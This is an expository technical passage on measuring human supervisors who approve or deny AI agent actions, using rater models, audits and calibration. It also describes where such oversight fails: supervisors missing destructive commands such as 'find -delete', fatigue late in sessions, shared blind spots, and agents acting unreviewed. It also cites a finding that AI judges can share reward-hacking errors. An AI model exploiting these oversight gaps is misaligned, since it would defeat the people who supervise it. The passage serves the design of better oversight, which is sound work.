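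When two supervisors answer the same request, only one answer can take effect. The supervisor whose answer counts knows that approving a deletion will really delete the folder, while the other is answering a hypothetical question and may answer more casually. Tossing a coin for each shared request to decide whose answer counts keeps the hypothetical role from always going to the same person.

The requests that get a second judge should also be chosen at random. If Ruth chooses them, she will probably send the ones she finds difficult, and the sample will reflect her doubts rather than the agent's work. The random draw can still favour borderline requests, as long as it uses probabilities fixed beforehand. Random assignment matters even more for requests that only one supervisor sees, because the risks don't cancel out as they do when two supervisors judge the same request. If Ruth gets all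 the database work, no calculation on those requests alone can separate her strictness from the risk of the work.

### Keeping supervisors connected

Larger organisations have many supervisors, most of whom never see each other's requests. Putting their decisions on one scale is called linking, and it works only if shared cases connect everyone, directly or through others. Suppose Ruth and Colin share cases, and so do Dana and Amir, but the two pairs have none in common. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a manual page for the rater-model program Facets, explains that every value in one group can then shift by the same amount relative to the other without changing how well the model fits. Facets prints a warning, which users may miss, but it still gives a severity for all four people, even though infinitely many other sets of values would fit equally well.

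Sending some of Colin's requests to Dana would join the groups. Ruth's gap from Dana could then be estimated by adding her gap from Colin to Colin's gap from Dana, but the errors would accumulate too. If each link has a standard error of 0.34, the standard error is 0.48 across two links and 0.68 across four, so a long chain gives only a rough estimate of the gap between the two people at its ends.

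A set of anchor actions avoids the chain. An anchor action is a fixed, recorded request that several supervisors judge, so supervisors who have judged the same set can be compared directly. The same set can also be used to check one supervisor at different times. For continuing work, Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two raters and having at least one rater work on every batch.

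Having different supervisors judge some of the same actions is worth the extra answers. *Judging Plans and Facets* (Linacre, 1997) compares three plans for 12 judges marking three essays by each of 32 students. Having every judge read every essay takes 1,152 ratings. A rotating plan connects all the judges with 180, and a minimal plan needs only 96, with each essay read once. Fewer ratings give less precise estimates. The minimal plan also connects judges only by sending each student's three essays to three different people, so it relies on the student being about equally able in all three. The equivalent for approvals would be to treat deleting `old-build` and deleting `old-dist` as the same action. If only one of those folders has a backup, the model will attribute the difference in risk to the supervisor's strictness.

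Shared cases are still not enough if all the disagreements go one way, because the paired formula then gives an infinite result, such as ln(30/0). With few denials, a zero count in one direction is quite likely and may reflect only a small sample. Winsteps needs at least one case on which the first judge is higher and one on which the second is, either directly or through other judges. The Winsteps advice is to run invented answers through the program before collection starts, to check that the plan connects everyone, and to analyse the real answers as they come in, while a few more shared requests can still fix a gap.

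When overlap is impossible, requests can be assigned to supervisors at random, though this is a weaker substitute. The average risk should then be about the same for each supervisor, so a difference in refusal rates reflects strictness. Random assignment takes far more decisions than overlap, and it is hard to arrange when Dana knows nothing about Ruth's project.

### Actions with known consequences

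However many supervisors take part, their answers show only how severe each is relative to the others. Adding a constant to every supervisor's severity and subtracting it from every risk changes no prediction, just as with Ruth alone. If all of them are too lenient, the model will rate the actions as safe.

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) shows how badly judging a program by its agreement with human labels can mislead. Suppose the labels are right 90% of the time. A program that is always right will agree with them 90% of the time, but so will a program that is right only 80% of the time, if it repeats every human mistake and adds as many of its own. Both get the same score. An agent that learns from approvals is more likely to resemble the second program, because human mistakes are part of what it learns. The paper also shows that a larger panel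 doesn't necessarily help, because a single rater can put two programs in the right order while a panel of three reverses it. When each item has a right answer, the paper recommends getting it for at least some of the items, as radiologists do with biopsies.

A team can find out what an agent's actions do by running a command in an isolated copy of the project and counting the missing files, or by reusing requests that led to past incidents. It can then show supervisors these requests, along with similar-looking harmless ones, and block each action after the supervisors answer so that nobody loses anything.

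Suppose Ruth and Colin each judge 20 deletions that would destroy files with no backup and 20 harmless lookalikes. Ruth denies 19 of the destructive requests and 14 of the harmless ones, while Colin denies 8 destructive requests and 1 harmless one. Their disagreements alone would show that Ruth is stricter. Knowing which requests are destructive also lets us see that Ruth prevents nearly all the damage but needlessly refuses 14 requests, and that Colin lets through 12 of the 20 destructive deletions. If Colin also approved the one destructive request that Ruth approved, anyone comparing only their answers would have taken their agreement as evidence of safety.

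Even when the consequences of an action are known, how strict a supervisor should be depends on how much loss the organisation is willing to accept. A test can establish that a command has a 2% chance of destroying a day's work, but not whether an agent should take that chance without asking. Somebody has to decide how much loss is acceptable and write it down before anyone can call Ruth too strict.

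Robotics researchers have tried calibrating each teacher against known answers. In *MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022), people taught a simulated car by turning a steering wheel to correct its driving. Some people turn too far or not far enough, and some react too early or too late. The researchers prepared 16 recorded drives, the first four for practice, and used a path planner to calculate the right steering at every moment. A neural network learned from the corrections of 76 people how each person's steering differed from the planner's, and summarised each person's habits in a short list of numbers.

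Another 42 people then steered through the same drives so that the network could estimate their habits. Afterward, they taught the car a new task, which was to reach an orange ball without hitting anything. On the calibration drives, the network improved their corrections by 37.6%. In the new task, the car reached the ball 2.1 times as often as it did with DAgger, a standard method that uses corrections as given. The advantage over DAgger was related to how late or early a person tended to react, as one would expect if the method was correcting for personal habits.

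The result is encouraging for calibrating supervisors, but steering is an unusually favourable case because a planner can calculate where the wheel should be. Someone must decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone can calculate whether Ruth should allow a deletion. The final task also resembled the calibration drives, and the participants were mostly students. Schrum and colleagues also assume that a person's style stays constant, though they expect it would change over a longer period.

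### Actions the agent no longer asks about

The approval log becomes less representative as the agent learns. Suppose Colin's agent asks about 1,000 requests in its first month, and he approves 970. The next month's requests are the same, but the agent now runs 900 routine ones without asking, including five that Colin would have denied. The log omits all 900 and contains only the other 100, of which Colin approves 75. His approval rate has fallen from 97% to 75% although his standard hasn't changed. Anyone who compares this log with a new supervisor's first month will conclude that Colin is stricter.

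Outcomes are missing too, but for the actions a supervisor refuses. D'Amour illustrates this problem, which statisticians call the selective labels problem, with lending. A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if a loan officer approved the loan, so old records can test a stricter rule but not a more permissive one. Similarly, someone can check whether the deletions Colin allows did any harm, but the ones Ruth refuses have no outcome. Her record can therefore show that she was sometimes too lenient, but never that she was too strict.

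A second supervisor fills in part of the gap, because Colin approves some requests that Ruth would refuse. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses such differences systematically, but calls the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong. A range is easier to defend. Suppose a proposed rule would allow 100 requests that Ruth refused. Any number of them, from none to all, might do harm, judging by her record alone. If Colin approves and runs 70 of the 100, and three do harm, the total must lie between 3 and 33, because the other 30 are untested. D'Amour notes that such ranges are usually wider, because nobody can see how two human decision-makers would each have handled the same case. A blind second judgement supplies that information, provided that people answer as they would if the decision were live. A trial in an isolated copy may be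 the only way to find out whether the 30 requests that both refused would do harm.

To recover the missing decisions, the agent has to keep asking about a random sample of the actions it would otherwise run alone, before it runs them. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for AI decisions in general, in which an auditor reviews every low-confidence decision and each of the others with a small fixed probability. An error that had a 5% chance of being reviewed counts as 20 errors, to account for those that weren't reviewed. The agent can also sample actions it has learned to block, so that Ruth occasionally gets a chance to allow a deletion.

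For Colin's agent, a 5% sample means 45 extra questions a month. The weighted count of unwanted actions is right on average, but only five of the 900 actions are unwanted, so the sample will contain none of them in about three months out of four. A year's sample would catch about three of 60. The method of Gibbs and colleagues keeps the share of errors that escape review close to a chosen target, but its guarantee is also loose when errors are rare. One term in its margin is 1 divided by the product of the sampling probability and the total number of errors, including those in decisions that the auditor always reviews. Colin would deny 30 of the 1,000 actions each month, so this term is 1/(0.05 × 30), or 67 percentage points, after one month. After a year, with 360 errors, it is about 6 points. Sampling more heavily where a mistake would do more harm is sensible, and the weights remain valid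 if the log records each sampling probability.

Gibbs and colleagues assume the auditor is always right. When the auditor is Colin, an "error" is an action he would have denied, so a `find … -delete` command he misunderstands will pass his spot checks whatever the sampling rate. Part of the sample therefore has to go to another supervisor, and part to someone who checks what happened to the files.

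## Fitting a rater model to approvals and denials

Suppose Dana and Amir supervise copies of the same agent and have judged the same 300 requests without seeing each other's answers. Of these, 100 were to read a file, 100 to delete one and 100 to publish a report, and the requests of each kind were similar enough to count as one action.

| Action | Amir approves | Dana approves | Amir's logit | Dana's logit | Dana minus Amir |
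|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 88% | 95% | 1.99 | 2.94 | 0.95 |
| Delete a file | 27% | 50% | −0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Publish a report | 73% | 27% | 0.99 | −0.99 | −1.99 |

A rater model uses approvals and denials to estimate how strict each supervisor is and how risky they consider each action. The most widely used rater model works well on the first two rows but fails on the third.

### The many-facet Rasch model

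Linacre (1989), in *Many-faceted Rasch measurement*, extended a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch had devised for intelligence and attainment tests. In Rasch's model, the chance of a right answer depends on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Linacre's version adds further influences, or facets, such as the strictness of the person marking the answer. For a yes-or-no decision, it gives the same equation that separated Ruth's strictness from Colin's:

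logit *P*(approve) = θ − β − λ.

The agent's competence θ, the action's estimated risk β and the supervisor's severity λ are all measured in logits, so an extra logit of risk lowers the chance of approval as much as an extra one of severity. Dana and Amir supervise the same agent, so θ can stay at zero.

As with Ruth's record, the equation doesn't fix the zero point, so analysts usually make the severities add up to zero. Amir is about one logit stricter than Dana on both reading and deleting, so his severity is 0.5 and hers is −0.5. The estimated risks are −2.5 for reading a file and 0.5 for deleting one. For Amir and reading, the equation gives 0 + 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, or an 88% chance of approval. For Dana and deleting, it gives 0 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0, or 50%.

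The two supervisors' approval rates differ by 7 percentage points on reading and 23 on deleting, and a single difference in severity explains both gaps. The model reproduces four approval rates with only three adjustable numbers, so the fit is a real but small test of the model.

A supervisor of average strictness would approve an action with an estimated risk of zero half the time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement, compares this kind of scale to degrees Celsius, where differences are meaningful but ratios aren't, so an action at 2 is not twice as risky as an action at 1. The zero also moves when the group of supervisors changes. If Ruth joins Dana and Amir and is stricter than both, the average strictness rises, and Dana and Amir will look more lenient than before although neither has changed. To compare results over time, it is better to keep the estimated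 risks of some anchor actions fixed.

### Estimates and their errors

With many supervisors and only partial overlap, the calculation needs a program such as Facets. The program starts with initial estimates of every severity and risk, and uses them to predict how many approvals each supervisor and each action should have. It raises its estimate of Amir's severity if it predicted more approvals from him than he gave, and its estimate of the risk of deletions if it predicted too many approvals for them. It repeats these adjustments until the predicted totals match the real ones.

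In Rasch's model, two supervisors who each approve 180 of the same 300 requests get the same severity, even if one denied mostly deletions and the other mostly file reads, because the estimate depends only on the totals. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter proves that, among models that depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, only Rasch's has this property, which statisticians call sufficiency. Sufficiency makes the model simple to estimate, but it also means that the severity figure doesn't show an odd pattern of denials.

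Peh and colleagues give the standard error as roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Each answer adds *p*(1 − *p*) to that total, so Dana's 100 answers about reading contribute 4.75 and her 100 about deleting contribute 25. If the risks were already known, the standard error of her severity would be 0.20 with the deletion answers alone and 0.18 with both sets, so judging 100 file reads would have made her team's estimate only slightly more precise.

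The gap between Dana and Amir is less certain because it includes the estimation error for both people, and the program also has to estimate the risks. The estimate from reading and deleting together is 0.98 logits, with a standard error of 0.26 and a 95% interval from about 0.47 to 1.50.

These figures assume that every answer is independent evidence. If Dana approved 20 deletions in a row during one hurried session, they amount to fewer than 20 independent judgements. Sunkavalli (2026) dealt with a similar problem in *LLM Judges as Raters*, where 12 language models had each scored 977 Brazilian student essays three times. Sunkavalli drew 1,000 random samples of essays, keeping each essay's scores together, and measured how much the severities varied between samples. A team can do the same by sampling whole sessions from its approval log.

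### An action that breaks the pattern

Amir approves 73% of the requests to publish a report, which puts the estimated risk of publishing at −1.5. The model then predicts a logit of 0 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 for Dana, or 88% approval. She approves 27%, a logit of −1, so the prediction is three logits too high. That gap is about seven times its standard error, far too large to attribute to chance.

Replacing the logit with a different curve wouldn't help. In any model that adds up the influences and converts the sum to a probability with a rising curve, a supervisor who is more lenient on one action has to be more lenient on all of them. Dana is more lenient than Amir on two actions and stricter on the third, so no model of this kind can fit.

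Fitting all three actions together gives worse results. Amir approved 188 of the 300 requests and Dana 172, so the program would estimate that Dana is stricter by 0.28 logits. It would also predict that Amir approves 42% of deletions and Dana 35%, when the true figures are 27% and 50%. A reader who saw only the severities would think the two were nearly interchangeable.

The three-logit error doesn't show who is right about publishing. Estimating the risk from Dana's answers instead of Amir's gives 1.5, and the model then predicts that Amir will approve 12% of the requests. He approves 73%, so the model is again wrong by three logits, but now Amir looks reckless. Perhaps Amir hasn't noticed that the reports contain customers' names, or Dana doesn't know that only colleagues can open the page. A third supervisor's answers could show which of them is unusual, but finding out who was right requires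 checking what the reports contained and who could read them.

Perhaps neither is mistaken. Deleting a file risks losing something, while publishing a report risks disclosing something, and a person can be relaxed about losses and strict about disclosures. In that case, the model should have two severities for Dana, one for each kind of harm. Averaging them would make the limits too strict for deletions and too loose for publishing.

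### Fit statistics

Programs detect such failures through residuals, the differences between actual and predicted answers. An approval counts as 1 and a denial as 0. If the prediction for Dana is 0.88 and she denies the request, the residual is −0.88. Dividing it by the standard deviation, √(0.88 × 0.12) = 0.325, gives −2.7, and squaring that gives 7.3. An approval would give 0.14. The average of these squared values over Dana's 100 answers about publishing is 5.4. It should be about 1 if the model is right.

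This plain average is called outfit. A related statistic, infit, divides the sum of the squared residuals by the sum of the variances, which gives more weight to borderline requests. If Dana accidentally denies a file read that she had a 95% chance of approving, that one answer adds 19 to the sum behind her outfit but has a much smaller effect on her infit. High outfit with normal infit therefore suggests a few odd answers to easy requests, which are worth looking up one by one. A value well below 1 means the answers are more regular than the model predicts, as they would be if a supervisor followed a fixed rule such as refusing every `rm`.

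A supervisor's overall fit can look fine even when the model fits one kind of action very badly. A common rule of thumb accepts fit values between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose publishing, with a fit value of 5.4, makes up only 2% of Dana's decisions, and the model fits all the others perfectly, with a value of 1. Her overall value is then 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 5.4 = 1.09, well within that range. Fit therefore has to be calculated separately for each combination of supervisor and kind of action, at least for the kinds that could do serious harm.

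Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one rater model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries and another to ratings by 17 language models. Overall, both fitted well, with standardized residuals that averaged nearly zero and had a standard deviation close to 1. But the language models' large residuals were concentrated in judgments of whether a summary was factually consistent with its article. In 74.7% of those cases, the residual was larger than the language models' median, compared with 34.8% for judgments of coherence. Cong and colleagues caution that a large residual may come from disagreement between raters, a poor rater model, or something the rater model leaves out.

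### Levels of autonomy

A supervisor can also choose a level of autonomy for each action. Say the levels are 0 for never, 1 for ask first, 2 for act and report, and 3 for act alone. The many-facet model then compares each level with the one below it:

ln(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = θ − β − λ − τₖ.

Here *P*ₖ is the probability that the supervisor chooses level *k*, and the threshold τₖ is how hard it is to get from the level below to level *k*. The thresholds also need a fixed zero, so they are usually set to add up to zero.

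Suppose the thresholds are −2, 0 and 2, and the values for deleting a file are the same as before. For Amir, θ − β − λ is −1, and subtracting each threshold gives 1, −1 and −3 for the three steps up. "Never" has a weight of 1, and multiplying by *e* to the power of each step in turn gives the other three responses weights of 2.72, 1 and 0.05. Dividing each weight by the total gives probabilities of 21%, 57%, 21% and 1%, so Amir will most often choose "ask first". For Dana, the same calculation gives 6%, 44%, 44% and 6%, so she is equally likely to choose "ask first" and "act and report".

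The thresholds should rise from each level to the next. If the second were lower than the first, "ask first" would not be the most likely choice at any degree of risk, and supervisors would tend to go straight from "never" to "act and report". That usually means supervisors don't understand "ask first" or have no use for it, and whoever runs the system should redefine it or merge it with a neighbouring level.

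Each supervisor can also have their own thresholds, which helps to distinguish a strict supervisor from one who answers "ask first" to nearly everything. The strict supervisor's choices are all lower than other people's, while the other supervisor's are too high for dangerous actions and too low for safe ones. Examiners call this second habit central tendency. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) covers it as one of five rater effects. But individual thresholds require plenty of answers at every level from every supervisor, which few teams will have.

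### Other rater models

Generalizability theory estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the person, the item, the rater and their combinations, which helps in deciding how many supervisors to involve. In Sunkavalli's data, differences between essays and their topics accounted for 60.2% of the variation, differences in the judges' severity for 16.7%, and combinations of particular judges with particular essays for 14.3%. Correcting for severity would therefore remove only about half of the variation that came from the judges.

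The variance figures also show how much adding judges would help. The essay accounts for 60% of the variation in one judge's scores. Averaging over five judges would raise that to 88%, because the variation from other sources would shrink to a fifth. If approvals behaved similarly, five supervisors per action would be reasonable for setting a shared limit. But a variance doesn't measure how strict Dana is, and with yes-or-no answers it usually describes percentages rather than logits.

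A different family of models assumes that every action has a right answer. In Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, each action is either acceptable or not, and each supervisor has two success rates, one for denying unacceptable actions and one for approving acceptable ones. The program infers these rates and the right answers together from who agrees with whom. It needs at least three supervisors because with only two, the model has five unknowns and the table of their answers has only three independent numbers.

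The original version is too simple because it assumes that all cases of the same type are equally difficult. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, tested it on data from five dentists who had each examined roughly 4,000 X-rays for early tooth decay. Data simulated from the fitted model matched the real data on how often each dentist found decay, but not on how many dentists found it on each X-ray. A version with a separate difficulty for each X-ray matched the real data on both.

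The choice between Rasch and Dawid–Skene models depends on what the supervisors disagree about. A Dawid–Skene model estimates each supervisor's error rates, so it suits questions with a right answer, such as whether a command will delete files outside the `build` folder. If they disagree about whether a 2% chance of losing a day's work is acceptable, which has no right answer, the model would treat Amir's caution as a mistake. Its estimate would also usually match the majority's decision. Suppose a tenth of actions are unacceptable, and each supervisor denies 80% of those and approves 95% of the rest. If four supervisors approve a command and one denies it, the model gives a 99.7% probability that the command is acceptable. That calculation assumes the supervisors make errors independently, so the figure can't be trusted when all four who approved have the same blind spot.

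Another extension gives each supervisor a measure of consistency, which multiplies the whole right-hand side of the equation. A supervisor of average severity with a consistency of 1 would approve 92% of file reads and 38% of deletions. With a consistency of 0.3, the same supervisor would approve 68% and 46%, as if barely looking at the requests. This extension is the natural choice when some supervisors may be skimming, provided that they have judged both safe and dangerous actions.

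Sunkavalli found a related pattern in the language models' scores for four sets of English essays. In two sets, every model was harsher on the better essays than on the weaker ones. One set showed no such pattern, and the last showed the reverse. A single correction for severity would have been wrong at both ends of the scale in three of the four sets. But even if Amir and Dana are each consistent, rescaling can't account for their disagreement about publishing. Amir treats publishing as safer than deleting, while Dana treats it as more dangerous, and multiplying a supervisor's scale by a positive number doesn't change the order of the actions.

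Partial pooling gives steadier estimates when a supervisor has made few decisions. Under the assumption that supervisors' severities follow a bell curve, it pulls each estimate towards the average, more strongly when there is less evidence. Each supervisor's estimated difference from the average is multiplied by σ²/(σ² + *s*²), where σ is the spread of severities among supervisors and *s* is the estimate's standard error. Suppose σ is 0.7 and a new supervisor appears to be 1.2 logits stricter than average. After ten evenly balanced decisions, *s* is 0.63 and the pooled estimate is 0.66. If the original estimate is still 1.2 after 100 such decisions, the pooled estimate is 1.11.

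Pooling also prevents the infinite estimates that arise when a supervisor has approved everything. But it makes an unusual supervisor look more ordinary at first, as also happened when agents borrowed other people's data-sharing decisions. With only two or three supervisors, there isn't enough evidence to estimate σ, so whoever fits the model has to choose it.

All of these models treat severity as constant, and letting it change over time takes dated answers to the same actions.

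### Two applications to AI data

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed 6,312 ratings of news summaries from an OpenAI dataset. Fifteen trained raters had scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models but also human writers. In the 371 cases where at least two people had rated the same summary, agreement was poor to moderate. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy.

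In the graded model with separate thresholds for each rater, most raters had severities near zero, but three were consistently lenient and three mostly severe. One of the severe raters, rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale. Adjusting for these rater differences changed the ranking of the systems. T5 had the best raw average of the language models, but after the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above T5 and even above the human writers.

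Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked good only because lenient raters scored them. This may be partly true, but most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on, so a harsh rater would have lowered every system's average by a similar amount. They also fitted a separate model for each system because they could not estimate a single model that covered them all. Each set of estimates therefore has its own zero point, which may explain some of the change in the ranking. They describe the work as a proof of concept, and it is more convincing as a way to find raters like number 10 than as a new ranking of the systems.

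Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, come closer to the problem of placing a new supervisor on an existing scale. Earlier researchers had used the many-facet model to build a hate speech scale from 11,143 people's answers to ten questions about social media comments. Sachdeva and Boudol asked nine language models the same questions about 70 of the comments, each of which already had more than 200 human annotations. They fixed the comments' positions and the questions' difficulties at the values from the human data, so only the models' severities and thresholds could vary. The 70 comments correspond to anchor actions.

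All nine models flagged hateful content more readily than the median person. In this study, that counts as low severity, because a severe rater is one reluctant to choose the more hateful answer. Severities ranged from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to below −1 for Llama 3.3 70B.

But one severity per model was not enough. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of model and question, as one might add a term for Dana and publishing. Of these 90 terms, 30 were statistically significant, far more than chance would produce. Every model applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than its overall severity implied. Most agreed less readily that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine models became significantly more reluctant to flag comments. An automated permission reviewer might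 similarly become stricter or laxer if someone reordered its instructions.

The models also agreed with one another on questions where the rating scale did not work. When Sachdeva and Boudol built a scale from the models' answers alone, the thresholds for dehumanisation, violence and genocide were out of order. Yet the models' agreement was 0.758 for violence and 0.723 for dehumanisation, on a measure where 1 is perfect. The researchers measured agreement on the 70 comments and the thresholds on 5,990, so the two results don't describe exactly the same answers.

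They don't contradict each other, though. Suppose every supervisor chooses "never" for the same actions and "act alone" for all the others. The supervisors agree perfectly, but none of them has used the two levels in between. If a system then interpolates between their answers and sets an action to "act and report", it relies on a distinction none of them has made.

In both studies, the raters judged text rather than permission requests, and no action depended on their answers. They also used more of the rating scale than supervisors who approve nearly everything.

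### Few supervisors and many requests

Rater models come from examinations, in which many candidates answer a limited number of questions. An approval log is closer to the reverse, with a handful of supervisors and thousands of different requests. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied item response theory, the family of models that includes Rasch's, under similar conditions in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* In the AI benchmarks they considered, a few language models answer very many questions, and the models' abilities may be skewed or fall into clusters.

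Jiang and colleagues simulated answers based on six benchmarks under 18,000 conditions and compared four estimation methods. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and unreliable estimates for individual questions, particularly when there were few language models or their abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

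The objection applies fully whenever each request gets its own estimated risk. For the 300 requests that Ruth and Colin both judged, the paired formula put the gap between them at 0.92 logits. Joint maximum likelihood, which Facets normally uses, gives 1.83 for the same answers, exactly twice as much. When Ruth and Colin disagree about a request, the only evidence about its risk is one approval and one denial, so the program places the risk halfway between the two supervisors. Each supervisor is then only half the gap away from the request, and the program has to double the gap to account for the 30 requests that only Ruth denied and the 12 that only Colin denied.

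Adding supervisors reduces the exaggeration, to about 25% if five people judge every request. Collecting more requests doesn't help, because each new request adds another unknown risk. The paired formula avoids the problem because the risks cancel out. The design with Dana and Amir almost avoids it too, because each risk is estimated from 200 answers instead of two. But grouping requests by kind only works if the requests in each group are alike, and deletions with a backup are not like deletions without one.

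Partial pooling works poorly when supervisors fall into clusters. A company with a cautious security team and a permissive product team may have no supervisors in between. Pooling them all toward a common average would make the cautious supervisors look more lenient than they are and the permissive ones look stricter. Pooling within each team avoids this if each team has enough supervisors.

A team can find out in advance whether its data will support a rater model. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from Jiang and colleagues' simulations that researchers should check whether their method recovers known values with the numbers of respondents and items they have. For permissions, this means inventing severities and risks, generating answers for the planned supervisors and requests, fitting the model to them, and repeating the last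 two steps a few hundred times. The generated answers should include a realistic share of denials. If the invented gap in severity between two supervisors is 0.9 and the estimates centre on 1.8, the estimation method is wrong for the data. If the estimates centre on 0.9 but the stricter supervisor often comes out as the more lenient one, the team needs more borderline requests that both supervisors have judged.

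## Finding dangers the supervisor overlooks

A rater model can't correct for a blind spot, even if it estimates severity perfectly, because severity shifts all of a supervisor's decisions by the same number of logits and a blind spot affects only one kind of action. Suppose Ruth is 0.9 logits stricter than the average supervisor but approves 95% of `find` commands that end in `-delete`, because she takes them for searches. To correct for her severity, the model adds 0.9 to her logit of 2.94 and estimates that an average supervisor would approve 98% of them. The correction makes the command look safer because the model treats an approval from a strict supervisor as strong evidence of safety.

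Care in one kind of judgement often doesn't carry over to another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew about security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't, so knowing about incidents didn't seem to help.

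### A term for one supervisor and one kind of action

A rater model can represent a blind spot with an extra term:

logit *P*(approve) = θ − β − λ − φ.

Each φ applies to one supervisor and one kind of action, and statisticians call it an interaction term. Sachdeva and Boudol used such terms for language models and survey questions, and they interpret each term as a correction to severity for a particular question. If φ is positive, the supervisor is stricter about that kind of action than about others. A blind spot makes φ strongly negative.

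Winsteps' *Bias interaction DIF DPF DRF estimation*, a page of the Facets manual, explains that the program estimates these terms after the risks and severities, which it holds fixed while it adds up the residuals for each combination. Suppose Ruth has judged 40 `find … -delete` commands. Colleagues who know what `-delete` does refuse most of them, so the model predicts that Ruth will approve 8. She approves 30, so her residuals add up to 22. Each answer contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the information, or 6.4 in total. Dividing 22 by 6.4 gives a first approximation of 3.4 logits, which is too large because the relation between approvals and logits is curved. The exact difference between 75% approval and the predicted 20% is 2.5 logits, so φ is −2.5, with a standard error of about 0.37.

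The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* suggests taking a term seriously when it is at least twice its standard error, and Ruth's is nearly seven times its standard error. In the guide's example, 18 examiners marked German essays on three criteria, and 10 of the 54 combinations of examiner and criterion met this threshold. Chance alone would produce two or three. But with 10 supervisors and 50 kinds of action, there are 500 combinations to search, and about 25 would meet the threshold by chance. A team should therefore check a flagged combination with fresh requests before acting on it.

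The term φ measures only how a supervisor differs from colleagues, so it doesn't show who is right, as in Dana and Amir's disagreement about publishing. If four of five supervisors overlook a danger, the model will treat their approvals as normal and give a large positive φ to the one who noticed it. A team that looks only for unusual leniency will miss the supervisor who could have warned them about the danger.

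### Dangers that every supervisor misses

When all the supervisors overlook a danger, their answers can't reveal it. Let *r* be the risk, in logits, that fully informed supervisors would see in an action, and *m* the amount by which everyone underestimates it. The model can estimate only the difference, β = *r* − *m*. If it estimates β at −2.5 from the approvals, the action may be as harmless as it looks, with *r* at −2.5 and *m* at 0, or it may be much riskier, with *r* at 1.5 and *m* at 4. Collecting more answers can't settle which is true, because every supervisor would be expected to answer the same way in both cases. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a similar result for panels of AI judges. Without an outside reference or further assumptions, the judges' scores and disagreements can't reveal an error that all the judges share.

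Two supervisors can also share some of their mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term "false agreement" for cases in which two reviewers accept the same false claim. Applied to dangerous actions, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares that two supervisors wrongly approve, and ρ the correlation between their mistakes. The share that both approve is then

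*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If Ruth misses 20% of dangerous actions and Colin misses 30%, 6% will get past both of them if their mistakes are unrelated, and 13% if the correlation is 0.4. At worst, Colin catches none of the actions that Ruth misses. Nobody can tell from approvals alone which of these is true, because a joint approval looks the same whether the action was safe or dangerous.

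A partial remedy is to ask each reviewer two opposite questions. Anyone who agrees both that a command deletes files and that it leaves every file in place must be wrong once, so two reviewers who both do this share an error. When Gorbett and colleagues tested this on pairs of language models, it exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset, after they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes. It wouldn't expose Ruth's mistake, because she believes that `find` only searches, so her two answers would be consistent but both wrong.

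Larger panels help less than their size suggests. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) shows that averaging removes random error but leaves the bias that members share. By its formula, *k* members whose biases have a correlation of ρ are worth *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

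### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

A team can get the missing information by showing supervisors requests it already knows are dangerous. Anthropic published such an experiment in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic also tested auto mode, its automated reviewer, on the same commands.

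People blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other numbers in the table follow from these by subtraction.

| | People blocked | People approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

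People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue, a form of drift, evidently made people miss more dangerous commands. But it can't be the main cause of the misses, because people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands before they had much time to tire.

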